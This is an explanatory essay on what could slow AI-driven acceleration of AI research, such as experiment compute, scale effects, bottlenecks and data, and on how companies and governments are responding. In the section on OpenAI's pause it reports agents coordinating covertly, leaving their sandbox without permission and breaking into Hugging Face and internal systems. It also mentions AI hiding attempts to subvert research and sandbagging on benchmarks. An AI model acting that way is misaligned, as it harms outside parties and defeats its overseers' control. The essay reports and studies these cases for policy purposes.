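Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. AI then gives it the equivalent of a million researchers but no more chips, so each researcher has a tenth of a chip. They can think harder about what to test, but they can't test much more. If progress comes mainly from running experiments, most of the extra labour is wasted.

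But thinking can partly replace experiments. A researcher with more time can spot a flawed idea before testing it, or design one small experiment to replace several. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace research compute by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. In the growth law, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The weight of compute in research is γ. The condition for software progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ.

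| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Condition for acceleration on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1: labour can replace compute | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1: research needs both | β < 0 |

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips almost certainly prevents an explosion. One could happen only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed team of people could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

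The estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers, is based on what companies bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can use compute in place of people should therefore buy far more compute per person, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio about the same even when prices change. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, salaries and the rental price of chips.

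In the first version of the model, σ was estimated at 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute relative to salaries falls to a quarter of its old level, a company will use about 36 times as much compute per employee (4^2.58).

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's main training run, instead of raw compute. Suppose compute became four times cheaper relative to salaries while the main training run grew 100-fold. An experiment of that size now costs 25 times as much relative to a salary. If the company has 36 times as much compute per employee, it can run 36% as many of these experiments per employee as before. That is a much smaller cut than you would expect after a 25-fold price rise, which suggests that the company can't easily do without them. In this version σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers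 contribute nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, even though it is one of the quantities in the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which would make research compute nine times as large as training compute. The wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody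 outside the companies knows whether it did.

Small experiments can give the wrong answer. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small training runs to work out how a company should divide its compute between a larger model and more text. Their rule put too much compute into model size. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The two rules roughly agree over the range OpenAI tested but diverge for larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023's models, assuming that companies had been following the old rule.

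Chan and colleagues cite the same two studies to support the opposite view. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and more research could plausibly improve their methods. Whitfill and Wu include such extrapolation in their model. If a run a thousandth of the size of the main one is just as informative, a company can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change their conclusion. The loop escapes the limit only if AI keeps reducing the size of a useful experiment, for example by halving it every time the AI workforce doubles.

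More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for main training runs by the same proportion. As a cheap way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that depended on scale

Chips also matter because some of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from larger training runs. According to a common estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

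Researchers took a small modern Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. These included the switch from the LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer. Adding others' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76 times.

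They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The table shows these trends extended to the training runs of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
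|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

A gain of 3,360 times is 11.7 doublings, and the first two rows account for 10.4 of them, or 88%. Both of those gains grow with the size of the training run. At very small training budgets, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient, which is less than chips improved over a similar period.

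This makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving now. Suppose a company discovers nothing new but trains the same kind of Transformer with more computation every year. Its methods seem to improve each year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not when compared with the previous year's Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models shows progress of 63% a year by one comparison and zero by another. If the supply of chips were fixed, the gains that come from scale would stop, so estimates of r based on past efficiency gains may be too high.

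Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual models are wrong to treat algorithms and compute as independent, but they explain the pattern differently. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies kept making the runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

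A fixed stock of chips is also large. If AI discovered a design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, a company would immediately get the full benefit at today's scale. It would miss only the further growth of that advantage in later years. But the loop would then depend more on finding designs of that importance and less on the steady refinements that agents are good at.

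These figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain. Their study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models and before AI contributed much to research.

### Tasks that resist automation

If people have to keep doing 5% of the research, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20 times, however many AI researchers do the rest. The part people keep doing is most likely to be choosing a research programme, since AI has made the least progress there.

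But this limit rises as automation advances. If the human share halves every year, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the limit doubles every year, from 10 to 20 and then 40. Progress could keep speeding up even if AI never did everything. Tadepalli includes this possibility in his model of AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

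Their model also allows research in one field to help another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output then pays for more research in both. Two loops that are too weak to keep going on their own can sustain each other this way.

Suppose that making software 1% better raises the amount it improves each month by 0.7%. It would have to rise by 1% just to keep the percentage growth rate steady, so the software loop fades. Suppose the figure for chips is 0.6%, so that loop fades too. Now let a 1% improvement in either one also raise the monthly improvement in the other by 0.4%. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for two such loops to accelerate together:

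(1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) < 0.4 × 0.4

The left side measures how far the two loops fall short of accelerating on their own, and the right side measures how strongly they help each other. Since 0.12 is less than 0.16, progress accelerates in both.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all the software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation starts from fully automated software research, so it doesn't show what happens if some software tasks remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

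In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats three things as determining how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. AI companies now publish a good deal about the share of tasks but very little about bottlenecks. For example, the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic has risen quickly, but that can't show whether the last few tasks will take much longer to automate.

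### Research that can't be divided

Research may be harder to scale up than car production, where twice as many workers in twice as many factories can make twice as many cars. Extra researchers may simply duplicate each other's discoveries, and a repeated discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models understate this problem. They allow for some duplication, but they still imply that progress could be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

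His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. So the factory can use only a limited amount of research effort at any given moment.

Trammell calls whatever raises that limit "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents does something similar for programming. Carlini's 16 agents needed parallelization technology of some kind when they all got stuck on the same compiler bug.

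After AI takes over research, the outcome depends on how quickly this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary growth, research may speed up once without continuing to accelerate.

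AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies start with everything the others know, and they can read one another's code and experiment records without months of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together. A workforce that keeps growing could still reach that higher limit.

Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Developers may eventually train agents whose thinking varies more than people's does. AI could also speed up research by getting smarter instead of more numerous, which would make the limits of adding copies less important.

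There is very little direct evidence. In METR's work on the expenditure horizon, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made hardly any progress after the first few thousand dollars of a run. Human contributors could still speed up the training by 1% for about $2,500 of labour. But the agents' results came from a single run and don't show whether the agents were repeating work or had run out of easy improvements.

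Trammell proposes an experiment to separate the two. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, and find the group size at which adding more agents stops helping. They could then improve the coordination software and check whether that size changes.

### The length of training runs

The adjustments to a model during a training run have to happen in order, because each starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a company do more runs at the same time, but there is a limit to how much they can shorten a single run.

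The largest training runs can take three months or more. If testing takes another month, a company that trains one model after another can finish three a year, and a million AI researchers couldn't raise that to four without changing how the company trains its models. Each model could still be a bigger advance than the last, but as Ord shows, the time between generations limits how explosive progress can become.

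Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to keep improving the same model after its main training run, which takes less time than starting again. This has already produced large gains. Reasoning models depend on this additional training, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the computation used for the main run. But these models cost much more to use.

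The other way is to make training more efficient. If AI tripled the efficiency of a three-month training run, a company could train an equally good model in one month or use the full three months to train a better one. Language models' training efficiency has roughly tripled every year, but the largest runs still take months, so companies have evidently preferred better models to shorter runs. They might choose shorter runs if each new model greatly sped up the development of the next. It isn't clear how far either method can go, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much long processes like training would slow the loop.

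### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write good examples for a model that is already better than they are.

This problem mostly doesn't affect coding, because a model can produce its own attempts and a verifier can score them. Suppose each check takes a minute and 1,000 checks run at once. The model can then get feedback on a million attempts in about 17 hours. Testing a million possible drugs on living cells, at two weeks per test, would take about 38 years in a laboratory with room for 1,000 tests at a time. The results would also be less reliable, since cells can die for reasons unrelated to the drug.

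Most AI research resembles coding in this respect, because an agent can change a training program, run it on a small model and measure the result. So a shortage of data is more likely to keep AI's gains from spreading to fields such as biology than to stop AI from improving AI. The exceptions are decisions that only a full-sized training run can test, where feedback is almost as slow and expensive as in a biology laboratory.

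Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of that progress can't be repeated, because a company that has already removed the worst text from its training data gains little by doing it again. They are more optimistic about the tasks used for reinforcement learning, which AI could help design. They also cite a study's argument that most improvements in algorithms let models get more out of the same data, which would mean the supply of text matters less than it seems.

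### Chips, electricity and money

Companies can relieve several of these shortages by buying more computing power, which the thought experiment with fixed chips rules out. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

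The rule of thumb that Kwa borrows gives a rough idea of how much research would slow if compute for experiments grew more slowly. If that compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, research becomes about 1.7 times as fast (3.3^0.45). If it grows only 1.5-fold, research becomes 1.2 times as fast. To make up the difference, AI would have to make researchers about 1.9 times as productive every year, in addition to the gains it already brings.

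Making and running more chips requires factories, data centres and power stations that take years to build. A company might develop a much better model in March and have the money for twice as many chips by June, but still wait years for a data centre to house them. Local opposition adds to the delay. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

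Money could also run short. AI companies pay for much of their research with outside investment, so they depend on investors continuing to expect large profits. There is also a limit to how much any economy can spend. If spending on AI started at 1% of national income and doubled every year while income stayed constant, it would exceed the entire national income after seven years. Computing power can grow faster than spending because chips get cheaper, but it can't keep growing several-fold a year forever unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

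AI could eventually speed up the hardware side too, by designing better chips and running more of the factories. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives about a 50% chance that the software loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and about 80% for one through making more chips. These are judgements about whether progress would keep accelerating, not how soon. If a loop depends on building new factories, it can take years to make a difference, even if its eventual effect is large.

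### How good is the evidence for each limit?

The best evidence is for hardware delays, because it is easy to observe how long a factory or data centre takes to build. Those delays limit the wider loop, but software could accelerate despite them. The length of training runs is equally easy to observe, but its effect on the loop is harder to see.

The next factor that could slow the loop is that past gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments, and the main weakness of their evidence is how far they had to extrapolate from those experiments. There is also reasonable evidence for the projected shortage of text, but it probably matters less for AI research than for most other fields.

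The evidence on experiment compute is weaker, because Whitfill and Wu's answer reverses when they change one assumption. Experiment compute may still be the most important limit to investigate, because it could stop a software intelligence explosion altogether. There are detailed models of tasks that resist automation, but almost no measurements of how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Limits on parallel research have the least evidence, and Trammell describes them as barely studied.

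METR also looked for bottlenecks in its assessment of Anthropic and saw no major one for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding. Anthropic is still adding chips, so a year without a bottleneck there wouldn't show that the software loop could keep accelerating without more chips.

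## How are AI companies and governments responding?

If nothing else slows the loop, companies and governments have to decide whether to slow it. Chan and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that faster progress would leave society less time to steer AI and adapt to it. For example, testers who need six weeks to examine a new model could keep up if one arrived every six months, but not if one arrived every month.

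AI can speed up defences too, though not equally in every field. A model that finds security flaws can also help fix them. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. The group also warns that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to notice when something is wrong with it.

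Outsiders may not see the change coming, because companies use new models in their own research before they release them.

### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by Chan and colleagues in March 2026, proposes 14 measures that companies could track. Some show how much of the research is done by AI. Others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. The table shows seven of the measures.

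| Measure | What it would reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether AI is taking over work from paid staff | Larger training runs also raise it |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether more of it goes to the company's own agents | More efficient agents need less |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Hours don't show mental effort |
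| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as starting a training run | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Defects in AI's work | How many errors get past human reviewers | Nobody counts the errors that nobody finds |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the research | How much supervision the systems need | An AI system may hide its attempts |
| What agents may do without approval | How much authority people have handed over | Staff may not follow the written rules |

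Companies could report how they split research spending between staff and computing almost immediately, because the figures are already in their accounts. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on computing for research, so computing makes up 75% of the total. A year later, it still spends $2 billion on staff but spends $18 billion on computing, which raises computing's share to 90%. Agents may have taken over work it would otherwise have hired people to do, or it may simply have trained a much larger model. To tell which, you need to know how much of the computing power went to running agents.

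Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that classifies their activity from what is on their screens, such as writing code, designing an experiment or reviewing an agent's work. A researcher who spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 changes has half an hour for each. If her agents then produce 100 changes a week and her reviewing time stays the same, she has six minutes for each. That would be a warning sign, especially if the number of defects found later was also rising.

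Most of these measures show automation only after it has happened, and they could miss the most important step, when AI that already does everything except choose the direction of research learns to do that too. The figures might barely change at that point, even as progress speeds up enormously. Companies could also understate how much they have automated to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues therefore want independent organisations to check the figures, and suggest that governments collect the most commercially sensitive ones confidentially.

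OpenAI has since suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but not the later stages, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The same figures from Anthropic would help show whether reasoning training alone explains Anthropic's recent acceleration. But perplexity would leave out much of what makes a model a good agent, because models learn that after pretraining.

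### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that makes it possible to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. The company now says it has reached its threshold for accelerated progress. OpenAI's "High" threshold is instead based on how much a model helps researchers. A model meets it by helping as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024.

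Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and better alignment (the model behaving as people intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic also moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

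Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both claims can be true because a company can lose ground to a rival in six weeks while its researchers and agents keep working, so the training run starts later but with better methods.

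Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges.

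The wait lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. It adds little to a six-month cycle but makes a one-month cycle about 50% longer. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would turn a one-month cycle into three months, so there would be four generations a year instead of twelve. If each generation made software 50% better, software would improve about fivefold in a year instead of 130-fold. This overstates the effect somewhat, because a company could keep making progress with its older models during the wait.

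Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps to either commitment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Using a new model to make agents follow instructions more reliably, for example, is safety work, but it also makes the agents more useful for building the next model. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

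### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed down because of an incident in July. About 1,200 of its agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, but continued some research under tighter controls.

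On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work with it to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that for every 100 chips working on Astra, about 293 were already working on other models. Astra then lost 59 of those 100 chips and the other models gained 50, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers found other uses for the chips, which fits what staff told the company.

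A rule that restricts only the most capable model may therefore slow the loop less than it seems to, especially if researchers can develop new training methods on other models. But those chips probably contributed less than they would have with Astra, and the data cover one week at one company. Lifland prefers a limit on the total computing power a company may use for AI R&D. Under such a limit, switching to another model would not give the company more computing power.

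### Reporting duties and a legal speed limit

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its supervisors. But a company can describe its procedures without saying how much of its research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI R&D inside companies or don't specify which figures to report.

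OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, wants companies to tell the government how much of the self-improvement loop they have automated, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*. For now, investigators such as METR get only the access a company chooses to give them, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

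Access may not be enough. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that METR has no such power behind it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but expects that a company could satisfy the wording of the law without revealing much.

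Amodei now proposes letting the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be 32 times as long after those 18 months.

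A limit on capability growth would also need an agreed measure of capability. Companies could argue over which benchmarks count, or train models to score lower without making them less useful for research. A waiting period is easier to define because it mainly requires two dates, but inspectors would still have to decide which models count as new and check that nobody used them early.

### Should AI development slow down?

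In September, Amodei first called for companies to slow down. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking governments to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman is concerned that society needs time to "harden" against new capabilities.

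Competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. He wants to slow down but opposes a full pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

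Lifland also considers the American lead short, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would last. He wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, then resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses. The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. American companies can slow down and give up part of their lead if a few months are enough, but ten years of work would require an international agreement. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the AI Futures Project's proposal for such an agreement to a fairy tale.

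Delay can also do harm even if no competitor catches up. If AI would otherwise lead to a treatment that saves 600,000 lives a year, a two-month delay would result in 100,000 deaths. Those deaths would be terrible, but the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by more than 1 in 80,000. It is harder to know whether a delay would reduce that risk at all, since it could let a less careful developer take the lead.

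Other critics worry more about who would control the powers to slow AI development. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that favoured it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks the company's leaders are sincere. But sincere people can still write rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes this objection to Amodei's latest plan in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and adds that the plan has no safeguard against the regulators themselves. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare powers to slow development, but acknowledge that a government could use them against every company except a favoured one.

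Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements about which models are too dangerous while the science of measuring the risks is so immature.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that badly designed regulation could do. They would start with measures worth having even if the risk turns out to be small, such as better reporting and ways for rival countries to verify an agreement. If automated research crosses a danger threshold, they favor incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that companies can redirect computing power within a week, though its researchers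 chose the new uses themselves.
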